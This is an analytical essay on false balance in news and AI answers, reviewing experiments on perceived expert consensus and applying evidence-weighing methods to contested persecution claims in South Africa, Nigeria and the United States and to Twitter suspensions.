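In three experiments, American participants recruited online saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided over the other five. One group of participants saw only the counts. Another also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. Koehler then measured how sharply each person's estimates separated the good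 films from the mediocre ones.

| Film experiment | People analysed | Good films, counts only | Good films, counts and opposed excerpts | Loss of separation (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 184 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 0.29 |
| Second | 275 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 0.35 |
| Third | 281 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 0.59 |

The second and third experiments also had a group that read two typical reviews. The distortion was a few points, and everyone could still tell the good films from the mediocre ones, which scored around 54. It was largest in the third experiment, where participants had to read each excerpt in order to rate it. Koehler suspects that it would be larger still in ordinary news, where a quotation attracts more attention than a background statistic.

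Participants in the third experiment also judged how far the critics had agreed in general. Those who had read the opposed excerpts saw less agreement than those who had only the counts, by more than one standard deviation. Part of that gap may reflect real disagreement in the reviews the first group had just read.

Koehler's last experiment used statements about economics and analysed responses from 393 people. Each person saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, were unsure or disagreed. Two statements had strong support (93% thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed) and two divided the panel. Adding one comment from each side made people worse at telling the settled questions from the open ones (partial eta squared = 0.028). Nearly all of the effect was on the settled questions, where readers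 underestimated the agreement. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no difference to how much agreement readers perceived.

Koehler offers four possible explanations and does not choose between them. People may fail to allow for how a comment was chosen. For example, viewers of an interview with a sadistic prison guard generalised to other guards even after learning that the interviewers had picked him for his cruelty. Two opposed comments may lead readers to divide opinion into two camps and move towards the midpoint. Conflict may make readers feel generally uncertain. Finally, uninformative comments may dilute the effect of the informative count. Koehler thinks this last explanation is the least likely, because pairs of typical reviews did less harm than opposed ones.

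### Can a statement of the evidence repair the damage?

Imundo and Rapp (2021) found in three experiments on climate change that weight-of-evidence reporting can still help, even if readers make mistakes with exact percentages in front of them. Participants read contrarian statements, sometimes alone and sometimes paired with the consensus view. Both versions lowered their estimates of expert agreement, whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. Among participants who then read a statement about the broader expert consensus, estimates and beliefs rose instead.

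The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Koehler compared people who had both the numbers and the comments with people who had only the numbers. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement could offset the contrarian's effect. A statement can more than offset that effect and still leave readers less accurate than if they had seen the statement without the contrarian's comment.

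In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), Rapp attributes the harm partly to memory. People tend to believe what comes easily to mind, so a claim they have seen in the news carries some weight when they see it again. He bases this explanation on his other research, not on these experiments. He also thinks some readers choose the more comforting side.

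Other studies have partly reduced these effects. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports that showing how experts are distributed between two claims reduced the uncertainty that conflicting claims can create. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a falsely balanced climate article lowered perceived consensus, but explaining in advance how such articles mislead prevented this. Telling readers about the consensus worked even better. But in an earlier experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, misinformation cancelled the benefit of consensus information, possibly because the misinformation attacked the consensus itself.

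The clearest null result concerns the number of speakers on each side. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 participants, mostly students at German universities, a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. Some versions had three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, while others had five advocates and one opponent. The ratio made no reliable difference to how much the discussion reduced support for the vaccine, even when every guest spoke. They designed the first of their three experiments to detect an effect of *d* = 0.34, a size they took from Dixon and Clarke's research, and the two larger ones to detect 0.2.

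Two other interventions helped. A short text about false balance, shown before the discussion, protected people slightly. It accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation on most outcome measures, but had no reliable effect on general attitudes in the last experiment. An advocate who answered the opponent's arguments helped more, accounting for 6% to 15% of the variation in the two larger experiments.

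Schmid and colleagues' results suggest that much of the harm comes from hearing an unsupported claim, however many people speak for each side. Imundo and Rapp's findings suggest the same, since contrarians did damage even when they appeared alone. Giving the weaker side less space may therefore achieve little unless the writer also explains what is wrong with its claim.

### Stories that leave a factual dispute open

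The experiments closest to political conflict test for a different kind of harm. Raymond Pingree asked 538 college students to read one of four versions of an invented news story about a health care bill. In the story, opponents said the bill would cost far more than the estimated $200 million and would duplicate the existing Medicaid programme. Two versions left these disputes open, while the other two added facts that showed which side was correct. The students then answered three questions. One of them, quoted in Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports* (2011), asked how far they agreed that "If I wanted to, I could figure out the facts behind most political disputes."

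Among students interested in health care, those who read a story that left the claims unchecked were less confident that they could find the truth. Pingree thinks readers learn from such stories that they can't determine political facts. He speculates that these readers might disengage from politics or tolerate dishonest politicians, but he did not test either possibility.

Every version of the story included the disputes, so the experiment can't show whether leaving them open lowered readers' confidence or settling them raised it. The university's summary describes the result as harm. A passage from Pingree's paper, quoted in *Political Efficacy and Journalism* (2011), describes it as a gain from "adjudication", his word for a journalist working out which side is right. The difference matters to editors because only the first reading means that a story that leaves disputes open makes readers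 worse off than no story.

Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs*, ran a fuller test with 436 undergraduates. Everyone read an article in which protesters and a company gave different accounts of a protest over labour and environmental issues that had got out of hand. For half of them, the article included three more paragraphs in which the journalist assessed the claims and found each side right about some things and wrong about others. Those readers held more accurate beliefs afterwards, whatever their politics, and there was no sign that the corrections strengthened false beliefs (a backfire effect). According to the American Press Institute, they also rated the article as slightly less biased and more credible (5.64 against 5.23 on a scale from 0 to 10) and said it better met their need for information (4.45 against 3.80).

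The extra paragraphs left readers with little interest in the issues less confident that they could work out what was true in politics, whereas interested readers in the earlier experiment became more confident. A journalist who settles a dispute in detail may therefore help interested readers but confuse the others.

The mixed finding may also have made the journalist easier to trust, because it partly supported both camps. Readers could be less receptive to a verdict wholly against one side. In two studies summarised in Nieman Lab's *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (2024), people were warier of a journalist who declared a claim false than of one who declared it true.

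### Experiments with AI answers

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested a related question by having people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI. Belief, which averaged about 82 beforehand, fell by 11.0 points after an ordinary conversation, by 11.6 when the AI used only facts, and by 3.8 when it used none. This suggests that evidence accounts for most of the persuasion, as the rebuttals did in the vaccine discussions.

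*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) examines warning people in advance. In one version, researchers told users that an AI can present information selectively and emphasise one side. In another, they also told users which side they had instructed this AI to argue. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied how detailed and confident an AI's response was, and recorded people's beliefs before and after they read it. It also asked people which position they thought the AI had taken. That question is a useful check for qualified answers, because a user may miss the verdict in a hedged paragraph.

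None of these experiments compares an AI answer that balances two claims with one that indicates how well the evidence supports each. The news experiments are still the best guide to that comparison.

### How far the results carry over to persecution claims

Dixon and Clarke's mechanism depends on readers treating the people quoted as representative of experts. Spokesmen for the Hill and the Valley obviously represent their communities, so a reader may conclude nothing about what fire investigators think. She may still conclude that the evidence must be mixed, the inference Aikin and Casey criticise. However, these experiments measured beliefs about experts and the facts, not about how good the evidence was.

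Koehler's explanations are more general. People can forget how somebody chose a quotation, or drift towards the middle of two camps, on subjects other than film and economics. A conflict between two communities already has two camps. The finding most likely to apply to such a conflict is that outsiders with no stake in it, shown one matched statement from each side, will think the evidence is more evenly split than it is, even if the answer also includes the correct totals.

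The effect on readers with a stake in the dispute is harder to predict. Koehler deliberately used topics on which participants had no strong views, and left open whether the results would hold for people with strong opinions. McCright and colleagues found that climate misinformation affected conservatives but not liberals, so whether it has any effect can depend on the reader's identity. A Valley resident who lost her home will probably dismiss the Hill spokesman, however much space he gets. Balance might change only her opinion of the source and not her beliefs, which would be consistent with the hostile media effect.

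Correcting false balance by stating the expert consensus is the finding least certain to carry over to ethnic conflict, because there may be no consensus to state. For Bosnia, a writer can cite the two independent counts of the dead, but in many conflicts the only records come from the parties. A slim majority of experts also does little to persuade people, judging by *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025). Participants were told that 58.2% of experts agreed that such life exists, and among the 5,106 who took in the figure, average belief fell from 4.53 to 4.46 (*d* = −0.11). That topic is remote from ethnic conflict, and the small shift may have been reasonable, since a 58% majority gives people little reason to change their minds.

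In a conflict, the losing side usually attacks the investigators, which seldom happens in a laboratory. Van der Linden's result suggests that such attacks can cancel the benefit of citing the investigators, even when their finding is strong. Counting each side's supporters is no substitute, because a larger community can produce more spokesmen, and Schmid and colleagues found that extra speakers persuaded nobody.

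Pingree's results apply to disputes that somebody can check, even without a panel of experts. They plausibly extend to the checkable parts of a persecution claim, such as how many houses burned, at least for interested outsiders. His story was about an invented bill, so few readers can have felt that their own people's suffering was in question. The results don't help with comparing lost lives and a lost language, where the journalist has no fact to add.

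All these researchers also chose cases where they knew the right answer, so they could count it as an improvement whenever readers moved towards the stated verdict. Readers would presumably move towards a wrong verdict too, so the experiments support stating the weight of evidence only where the writer has assessed it correctly.

### What a direct test would need

An experiment on two groups' victimhood claims would have to control the facts participants see while still drawing on their real loyalties, as Hewstone and colleagues did in Northern Ireland. A new version could give each participant records of arson in two communities and an AI answer about them that either balances the two sides or weights them by the evidence.

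The records should clearly favour one side in half the cases and support both sides about equally in the other half. Without the equal cases, an assistant that always named a winner would look accurate. The researchers would also have to swap which community the records favoured, to separate the effect of the evidence from sympathy for a particular group. Some participants should read the records without an answer from the assistant, to show whether a balanced answer does harm or merely fails to help.

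The questions would need to ask about each part of the claim separately, since an answer might make readers' beliefs about the number of fires more accurate and their beliefs about motive less accurate. It would also help to ask whether readers who learn that the Valley lost more begin to dismiss what the Hill lost, because an answer that corrected the totals but had this effect would introduce a new error.

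Such a test would have to be large. Suppose a balanced answer misleads people by *d* = 0.3 when the evidence is unequal and not at all when it is equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 350 people in each of the four combinations of answer and evidence, or 1,400 in all. Testing it separately in each community and among outsiders would take about 4,200 people, not counting a control group that reads no answer. The researchers would then have to tell participants that the attacks were invented, and if Rapp is right about memory, some would still half-believe in them.

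## How can one tell whether two claims of persecution are equally supported?

In such an experiment, the researchers know which community the records favour because they wrote the records. Anyone answering a real question must rely on records that other people kept, often for their own purposes. The procedure below applies the same standards to both groups without assuming that the verdicts will be the same.

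1. Fix the place, the period and the definition of an incident.
2. Count the incidents for both groups, using the same kind of source for each.
3. Divide by the number of people in each group who could have been victims.
4. Separate targeting from general violence.
5. Check who collected the data, how they did it and what they hoped to show.
6. State how uncertain the result is, and how large an error would reverse it.

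The first step has to come before the count, or each side will pick the period and definition that suit it.

### A worked example

Suppose group A has 2 million members and group B, in the same country, has 20 million. Last year there were 400 attacks on members of A and 1,000 on members of B, each with one victim. Investigators conclude that 10% of the attacks on A and 60% of those on B were targeted.

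| | Group A | Group B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 400 | 1,000 | B |
| Attacks per 100,000 people | 20 | 5 | A |
| Targeted attacks | 40 | 600 | B |
| Targeted attacks per 100,000 people | 2 | 3 | B |

B has more victims, but a member of A is four times as likely as a member of B to be attacked. However, a member of B is one and a half times as likely as a member of A to be attacked because of who they are. The bottom row comes closest to what lawyers mean by persecution, while a health ministry deciding where to send ambulances would want the attacks per 100,000.

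The bottom row also depends on the weakest evidence, the investigators' judgments of motive. Suppose they investigated every attack on A but only 20 randomly chosen attacks on B, and found that 12 of those 20 were targeted. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which puts B's targeted rate between 1.9 and 3.9 per 100,000. A's rate is 2, so B's is probably higher, but the two would be equal if the true share were 40%.

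The finding that A suffered more attacks overall is much more reliable. It would be wrong only if the police had missed three out of every four attacks on B while recording all those on A. That can happen where the police are hostile to B, but it should leave evidence, such as hospitals treating many wounded people who don't appear in police files.

### How far a piece of evidence favours one claim

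Statisticians have an exact way to ask how much more some evidence supports one claim than another. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if claim 1 is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if claim 2 is true:

LR = P(evidence | claim 1) ÷ P(evidence | claim 2)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help to choose between them.

In the example, claim 1 is that 60% of attacks on B were targeting, which would give B the higher targeted rate, and claim 2 is that 40% were, which would make the two groups' targeted rates equal. Each case of targeting that the investigators find is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under claim 1 as under claim 2, and each case without targeting is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds, as likely. They found 12 cases with targeting and 8 without, a result that is 1.5¹² × (2/3)⁸ = 1.5⁴, or about 5, times as likely under claim 1. If they had examined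 100 attacks and found targeting in 60, the percentage would be the same, but the result would be about 3,300 times as likely under claim 1.

Readers update their beliefs by multiplying the odds they gave beforehand by the ratio. A reader who thought claim 1 four times less likely than claim 2 would now think it slightly more likely, at odds of about 5 to 4. Another reader who started out more sympathetic to claim 1 could accept the same ratio and end up nearly certain. Applying equal standards means giving the same kind of evidence the same ratio whichever group it helps.

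The ratio also shows how little a spokesman's accusation proves. If he would allege persecution 95% of the time when it is happening and 90% of the time when it isn't, his statement has a ratio of 1.06. A slur painted on a door before a fire might be thirty times as common in targeted attacks as in others. Ratios can be multiplied together only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and ten newspapers quoting one police report count as one piece. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly in real disputes, but the method is still useful because it makes people consider how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false, which campaigners on both sides tend not to do.

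### Killings on South African farms

In May 2025 President Donald Trump said that a genocide of white farmers was taking place in South Africa. Some groups representing Afrikaners, the white descendants of mainly Dutch settlers, make the milder claim that attackers single out white farmers and the state neglects them. The South African government replies that farm murders are part of a wave of violent crime whose victims are mostly Black.

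Police linked 44 of South Africa's 26,232 murders in 2024 to farms and smallholdings, and eight of the dead were farmers. The Transvaal Agricultural Union, a farmers' organisation, counted 32 people killed in farm attacks that year, 23 of them white and nine Black. The definitions differ, but the union has strong reason to look for cases and still found fewer than the police, so it is hard to argue that the police are hiding most of them.

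Murder remains very common. SAnews, the government's news agency, reports that police recorded 5,427 murders from April to June 2026 (*Crime stats show areas of progress, but criminal threats remain*, 2026) and 5,590 from July to September (*SAPS records decline in most violent crime categories*, 2026). That is a yearly rate of about 35 per 100,000 people.

Whether farmers appear to face more danger than other South Africans depends on which deaths are divided by which population. The 2017 agricultural census found about 40,000 commercial farms, employing some 758,000 people. Dividing all 44 deaths by 40,000 gives 110 per 100,000, more than twice the 2024 national rate of about 42. But the 44 include workers and other residents, who are not counted in the 40,000. Dividing only the eight farmers by 40,000 gives 20 per 100,000, about half the national rate. That figure is also rough because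 some of the eight may have owned smallholdings that the census left out, and many farms have more than one owner.

The farmers' best reply is that the national murder rate is the wrong comparison. A police sample from 2009 suggests that murder is much rarer among white South Africans than in the whole population, so a white farmer may well be in more danger than a white accountant in Cape Town. Farms are isolated and help is often far away. Some attackers have tortured their victims, and some politicians still sing an anti-apartheid song with the words "Kill the Boer" (Boer means both farmer and Afrikaner). These are good reasons for farmers to be afraid and to ask for better policing.

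These records are weaker evidence of racial targeting. White people make up about 7% of the population and most of the victims in the union's count, but they own most commercial farms, so robbers who picked farms for cash, guns and vehicles would produce a similar pattern. Torture is also consistent with robbery, because robbers use it to find out where the safe is. A government committee that examined farm attacks in 2003 found that the motive was robbery in about 90% of cases and politics or race in about 2%. That inquiry is old, and a robber can also hate his victim, but no later investigation has found an organised campaign. Genocide requires an intent to destroy the group, at least in part, and nothing in these records points to such an intent. In February 2025 a judge in the Western Cape High Court dismissed the idea of a white genocide as imaginary.

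The government has also claimed more than its figures support. Two days after Trump confronted South Africa's president in the White House, the police minister, Senzo Mchunu, said that farm murders had always included "African people in more numbers". SAnews' *More farm murder victims are African, Police Minister* (2025) reports that he pointed to the six people killed on farms from January to March 2025. Two owners, two employees and a manager were Black, and one resident was white. Six deaths in one quarter are almost no evidence of a pattern over decades, and the police do not normally publish crime figures by race. The farmers' union found that most victims in 2024 were white. Mchunu may be right about the longer history, but he would need the records of earlier victims to show it.

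### Christians and Muslims in Nigeria

Nigeria has more than 240 million people, slightly over half of them Muslim and most of the rest Christian, according to Ecumenical News' *Religious persecution and security failure in Nigeria's Middle Belt highlighted in report*. Several conflicts overlap there. The jihadist groups Boko Haram and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) fight mainly in the north-east, and criminal gangs raid and kidnap in the north-west. In the central Middle Belt, armed groups from the mostly Muslim Fulani herding people attack farming villages, many of them Christian. Christian organisations say this amounts to persecution, and in late 2025 the US government took up their case. Many Nigerian Muslims respond that the same gunmen are killing Muslims too.

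Two datasets seem to support opposite answers. Journalists most often quote the one from ACLED, an independent organisation that records conflicts worldwide. The other comes from the Observatory for Religious Freedom in Africa (ORFA), which studies religious violence specifically. Vanguard's *Nigeria's Security Crisis* (2026) reports ORFA's latest totals.

| | ACLED, January 2020 to September 2025 | ORFA, 2020 to 2025 |
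|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 20,409 | 42,033 |
| What it compares by religion | Deaths where the victims' religion was a reported factor | Deaths by the victims' religion, whatever the motive |
| Result | 317 Christians, 417 Muslims | About twice as many Christians as Muslims |

The results by religion are compatible because ORFA compares harm and ACLED compares targeting. Both could be right if many more Christians than Muslims died but reporters seldom recorded religion as the reason. ACLED's ranking also depends on whether one counts attacks or deaths. It logged 385 religiously targeted attacks on Christians and 196 on Muslims, but more Muslims died in such attacks.

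The best case for the Christian claim starts from the fact that ACLED's category includes only 734 deaths, under 4% of the civilian deaths ACLED counted. Gunmen who burn a Christian village seldom tell reporters why, so an attack with a religious motive can easily be recorded without one. ORFA also argues that focusing on jihadists obscures most of the killing. It attributes only 12% of civilian deaths to Boko Haram and ISWAP, and in earlier work it blamed Fulani armed groups for a much larger share.

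Adjusting for population may strengthen this case. Nationally the two religions are close in size, so twice as many Christian deaths means slightly more than twice the death rate. But Christians are a minority in many of the most violent states. For 2019 to 2023, ORFA found that 2.7 Christians were killed for every Muslim, or 6.5 after adjusting for the population of each state.

Muslims can reply that a victim's religion does not show the attacker's motive. Herders and farmers fight over land, water and cattle, and both sides take revenge; Fulani civilians have died in reprisals. Where the herders are Muslim and the farmers Christian, fighting over grazing would kill many Christians even if nobody cared about religion. In the north-west, the gangs and most of their victims are Muslim. Jihadists have also targeted Muslims on religious grounds, bombing mosques and killing those they consider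 apostates.

allAfrica's *Nigeria's Violence Far Worse Than Boko Haram Narrative* (2026) quotes ORFA's analyst Frans Vierhout as saying that the data leave "little room for ambiguity". His claim may be fair about how many people died, but it is too strong about why they died. Mission Network News' *What's the truth about violence against Christians in Nigeria?*, from a Christian outlet, goes further and treats ORFA's figures as confirming that attackers target Christians. A better test would compare attacks within one district. If gunmen attacked Christian farmers but spared Muslim neighbours with equally useful land, the difference would be hard to explain by grazing alone.

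The source of the data matters more here than in South Africa because the totals are disputed. ORFA's civilian toll is twice ACLED's for nearly the same period. ACLED relies heavily on media reports and probably misses remote villages, while ORFA counts only what it classes as terrorism-related violence and has a mission to document religious persecution. These differences don't show which total is more accurate.

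Some counts deserve less trust because the sources they cite don't support them. In 2025 the BBC examined a claim by the Nigerian group InterSociety that attackers had killed more than 7,000 Christians in about seven months. The deaths in the reports the group cited added up to about 3,000, and around half of the reports did not mention the victims' religion.

Another campaigning count passes at least a crude check. In *At least one Christian slain every 86 minutes in Nigeria, study says*, the news site Christian Daily International reports a US-based aid agency's finding that one Christian was killed every 86 minutes between 1 January and 8 September 2026, or about 17 a day and 4,200 in all. *842 Killed, 279 Kidnapped Across Nigeria in May* (allAfrica, 2026) cites a separate database, run by the consultancy Nextier, that recorded 842 people of all religions killed in May 2026, about 27 a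 day. If May was typical, a claim of 40 Christians a day would have failed the check because it exceeds the total for all religions, but 17 a day would make Christians roughly six in ten of the dead, which is possible and close to ORFA's ratio.

The evidence supports saying that large numbers of both Christians and Muslims have died, that jihadists have targeted both for their religion, and that Christian villages in parts of the Middle Belt have suffered disproportionately. It is still unclear how much of that violence is religious targeting.

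### Left-wing and right-wing violence in the United States

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Many conservatives said the left was waging a campaign against them. Vice President J. D. Vance called it "a statistical fact" that political violence was "a bigger problem on the left". Many liberals answered that the right had killed far more people, and pointed to the murder of the Democratic legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in Minnesota that June.

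Both sides can cite *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The study uses a database of 750 terrorist attacks and plots since 1994. The longest count of deaths is *Politically Motivated Killers*, by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

| Measure | Left-wing | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|
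| Attacks and plots, 1 January to 4 July 2025 (CSIS) | 5 | 1 |
| Attacks and plots per year over the previous decade (CSIS) | 4 | about 20 |
| Deaths, 2016 to 4 July 2025 (CSIS) | 13 | 112 |
| Deaths, 1975 to 2025 (Cato) | 68 | 363 |
| Deaths, 1975 to 2025, without the Oklahoma City bombing (Cato) | 68 | 195 |

The first row made news in 2025 because CSIS had counted more left-wing than right-wing incidents for the first time in more than 30 years. But that count rests on six incidents. If each had been equally likely to come from either side, a split of five to one or wider would happen about 22% of the time.

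Comparing each side with its own past gives a clearer result. At the usual rates, one would expect about ten right-wing incidents and two left-wing incidents in half a year. If incidents occur independently, the chance of one or no right-wing incidents is about 1 in 2,000, and the chance of five or more left-wing incidents is about 1 in 20. The fall in right-wing incidents is therefore better supported than the rise in left-wing incidents, provided CSIS coded 2025 the same way as earlier years.

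Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) lists five cases from early 2025 that CSIS left out and that could plausibly count as right-wing. In one, a 17-year-old active in neo-Nazi circles online allegedly killed his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump. Adding those five would bring the count to six right-wing cases and five left-wing ones. Including another half-dozen attacks and plots at schools that had at least partly neo-Nazi motives would widen the gap.

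Conservatives have an equally good list of disputed cases. CSIS left out more than 20 attacks on Tesla cars and premises by people who opposed Elon Musk's role in the Trump administration. It also classified three attacks linked to the war in Gaza as ethnonationalist, including one that killed two Israeli embassy staff. Counting all of these as left-wing would bring the left's total to at least 28.

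Daniel Byman, one of the study's two researchers, said in OPB's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* (2025) that the Tesla arsons did not count because nobody seemed to have tried to kill anyone. Yet the study counts six firebombings of anti-abortion premises in 2022, which the attackers carried out at night when the buildings were empty. The reason for the difference may be that CSIS calls the Tesla attacks economic vandalism. But applying one rule to both sets of fires would either raise the left-wing total for 2025 or lower the one for 2022.

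Later data still do not support a simple ranking. Zoschak and Keneally (2026) counted 74 attacks and plots in 2025 in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. Incidents linked to left-wing causes rose from two to seven, and white supremacist ones fell from four to three. However, the researchers found no clear ideology in 32 cases, and in another 16 the attackers came from online subcultures that admire violence for its own sake. The 39 completed attacks they counted killed 50 people. CSIS counted 40 attacks and 31 deaths for the full year, according to WaterISAC's summary, *Center for Strategic and International Studies*. The attack totals are nearly equal, but given the gap in deaths, the two organisations must have counted quite different attacks.

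CSIS has since revised its rules, and its *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) warns that the current data may not reproduce earlier figures, so anyone who quotes "five to one" today should give the date of the study.

Alex Nowrasteh, who compiled the Cato figures, prefers counting deaths to counting incidents because deaths are easier to count. The death counts favour the left's argument. Right-wing attackers killed 5.3 people for every one killed by left-wing attackers, or 2.9 if the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which a right-wing extremist killed 168 people, is excluded. The ranking still varies with the period. Cato divides the 51 years into 17 three-year blocks, leaving out Oklahoma City and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Right-wing attackers were the deadliest in eight blocks, Islamists in five and left-wing attackers in three, and one was tied.

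The Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* made the conservative objection to an earlier version, Nowrasteh's *Politically Motivated Violence Is Rare in the United States* (2025). That version gave 391 right-wing and 65 left-wing deaths, and the comparison that circulated excluded September 11 but included Oklahoma City. The objection is half right. Excluding September 11 doesn't change the ratio of right-wing to left-wing deaths, because the attackers were Islamists, but it does make right-wing violence look like the main threat overall. Including Oklahoma City nearly doubles the right-wing total. The new version excludes both attacks under a single statistical rule for attacks far deadlier than the rest, and gives the totals with and without them.

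Nowrasteh also corrected the list after critics sent in mistakes, which lowered the right's total and slightly raised the left's. Three other people then independently classified each killer's ideology, and the coders agreed 95.7% of the time. But they all used his list and his definitions. Their agreement shows that people who accept his categories apply them consistently, but it is weak evidence that the list includes the correct people, which is where his critics had found the errors.

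Different definitions also explain other conflicting figures. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that right-wing extremists committed 76% of extremist killings from 2015 to 2024, according to RSIS's *Western Far-Right Terrorism in 2025 and Beyond*. Unlike Cato's, its count includes killings that extremists committed without an ideological motive. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Foreign, Domestic, and Homegrown Violent Extremism* (2025) attributes 61% of incidents in the first eight months of 2025 to the far left. That figure covers 4,503 incidents and appears under a heading on global antisemitism, so it does not measure political violence in the United States.

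These datasets sort attacks by who committed them, so they don't directly show whether conservatives or liberals are the persecuted side. Ten of the 13 people whom left-wing attackers killed in the decade CSIS studied were police officers, whose politics nobody recorded. Many victims of right-wing attackers were Black, Jewish or Hispanic people whom the killers chose for their race or religion. To compare persecution for political belief, researchers would have to count attacks on people chosen because they were conservative or liberal. That count would be small, including Kirk and Hortman but not most of the dead in these datasets. Cato puts the yearly risk of dying in any politically motivated attack at about 1 in 4 million, even including September 11.

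### Account suspensions

American conservatives have long said that social media companies silence them. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues tested what suspension figures can prove about this claim. In October 2020 they collected 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts, half of which had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By the following summer, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

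The groups were the same size, so their suspension figures can be compared directly, and the gap is far too large to be chance. The conservative complaint looks well supported on outcomes alone, but the Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, and its accounts looked more likely to be automated. Either could lead to suspension under a rule that doesn't mention politics. Suppose a company suspends half of all accounts that often share such links and no others. If 39% of one group and 9% of the other share them often, the company will suspend about 19.5% and 4.5% of the groups, close to what happened, without treating similar accounts in the two groups differently.

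The same distinction applies to the South African case, where white ownership of farms could explain why so many victims were white. Unequal outcomes are a reason to look for unequal treatment, but finding it requires comparing people in the same position. For Twitter, that means comparing accounts that shared equally bad links equally often and differed only in their politics.

The rule may be biased even if the company applied it evenly, because somebody had to decide which sites were low quality, and professional fact-checkers may lean left. To account for this, the researchers also used ratings from ordinary Americans, in one version from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and in another from Republicans only. The Trump group still shared more links to sites that these raters distrusted. The team found similar patterns in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey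 experiments, covering 16 countries.

That answers the objection about who judged the sites, but others remain. Twitter chose to act against misinformation more than against other bad behaviour, and a company that chose differently might have suspended more liberals. The researchers also couldn't see why Twitter had suspended each account, so biased enforcement could have contributed to the gap in suspensions along with the difference in conduct. Their result shows that the gap doesn't prove bias, but not that Twitter was fair. It also doesn't cover how the company, now called X, has behaved under its later owner.

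### When someone says the data are biased

The side with less evidence can reply that its persecution went unrecorded, and sometimes it is correct. If police ignore one community's complaints, their records will show little persecution of that community. A lack of records is then nearly as likely if the persecution is happening as if it isn't, so it supports neither conclusion. The same is true when a government keeps investigators out of a region.

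One test is to look for data whose likely errors run against the finding. Ida B. Wells used a white-owned newspaper's lists for this reason, and it is also why the low count from South Africa's farmers' union is persuasive. Another is to see whether sources with opposite sympathies agree. The two counts of the dead in Bosnia, for example, agree on which group lost the most civilians. A third is to work out how large the bias would have to be. Critics of CSIS need only five missing cases to put the right ahead for early 2025, and Just Security could name them. To close CSIS's gap in deaths over the decade, they would have to find 99 missing victims of left-wing attackers, or show that CSIS had wrongly blamed the right for dozens of killings. Political murders attract a lot of attention in the United States, so an omission on that scale is unlikely.

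Someone who doubts a rule for classifying attacks can reverse the sides and see whether the rule still seems reasonable. Someone who wants to count arson at empty Tesla showrooms as left-wing terrorism should be willing to count arson at an empty abortion clinic as right-wing terrorism. Someone who attributes every Christian death in a Nigerian land dispute to religion should do the same for every Fulani herder killed in a reprisal. Anyone who treats the two sides differently needs to point to a difference in the facts, such as a threat the attackers made or a neighbour they spared.

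## When does rejecting balance become partisan tilt?

An editor who finds stronger evidence for one side's claim of persecution than for the other's has good reason to say so. But partisans often say that their opponents' claims have weaker evidence, and an article that drops balance because of the evidence can look much like one that drops it out of sympathy. Defenders of balance think sympathy is the real reason often enough to justify still treating both sides' claims symmetrically.

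### The case for keeping balance

In February 2020 Senator Tom Cotton suggested that the coronavirus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan. In a headline, the *Washington Post* called this a conspiracy theory that had already been debunked. Fifteen months later the paper removed both terms and acknowledged in a correction that nobody had determined where the virus came from, so a 2020 report that the origin was unknown would have needed no correction.

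Journalists' politics make such mistakes more likely to favor one side. In a 2022 Syracuse University survey of American journalists, 36% identified as Democrats, 3% as Republicans, and about half as independents. Journalists in a newsroom with that makeup may try hard to be fair, but few will notice when a colleague dismisses a conservative's claim too quickly.

People who feel judged may also stop listening. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 51% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media. The poll can't show how much of that gap the coverage caused, and Republican politicians' years of attacks on the press may also have contributed. The slight gain in credibility that Pingree, Brossard and McLeod found is only partly reassuring, because the journalist in their study had faulted both sides.

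How sure a writer should be before she states a verdict depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the verdict is right, *b* the good done by stating a right one, and *c* the harm done by stating a wrong one. Stating it does more good than harm on average when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a true one does good, she should wait until she is more than 80% sure. If a false report could send a mob into the street, the harm might be a hundred times the good, and she would need to be 99% sure.

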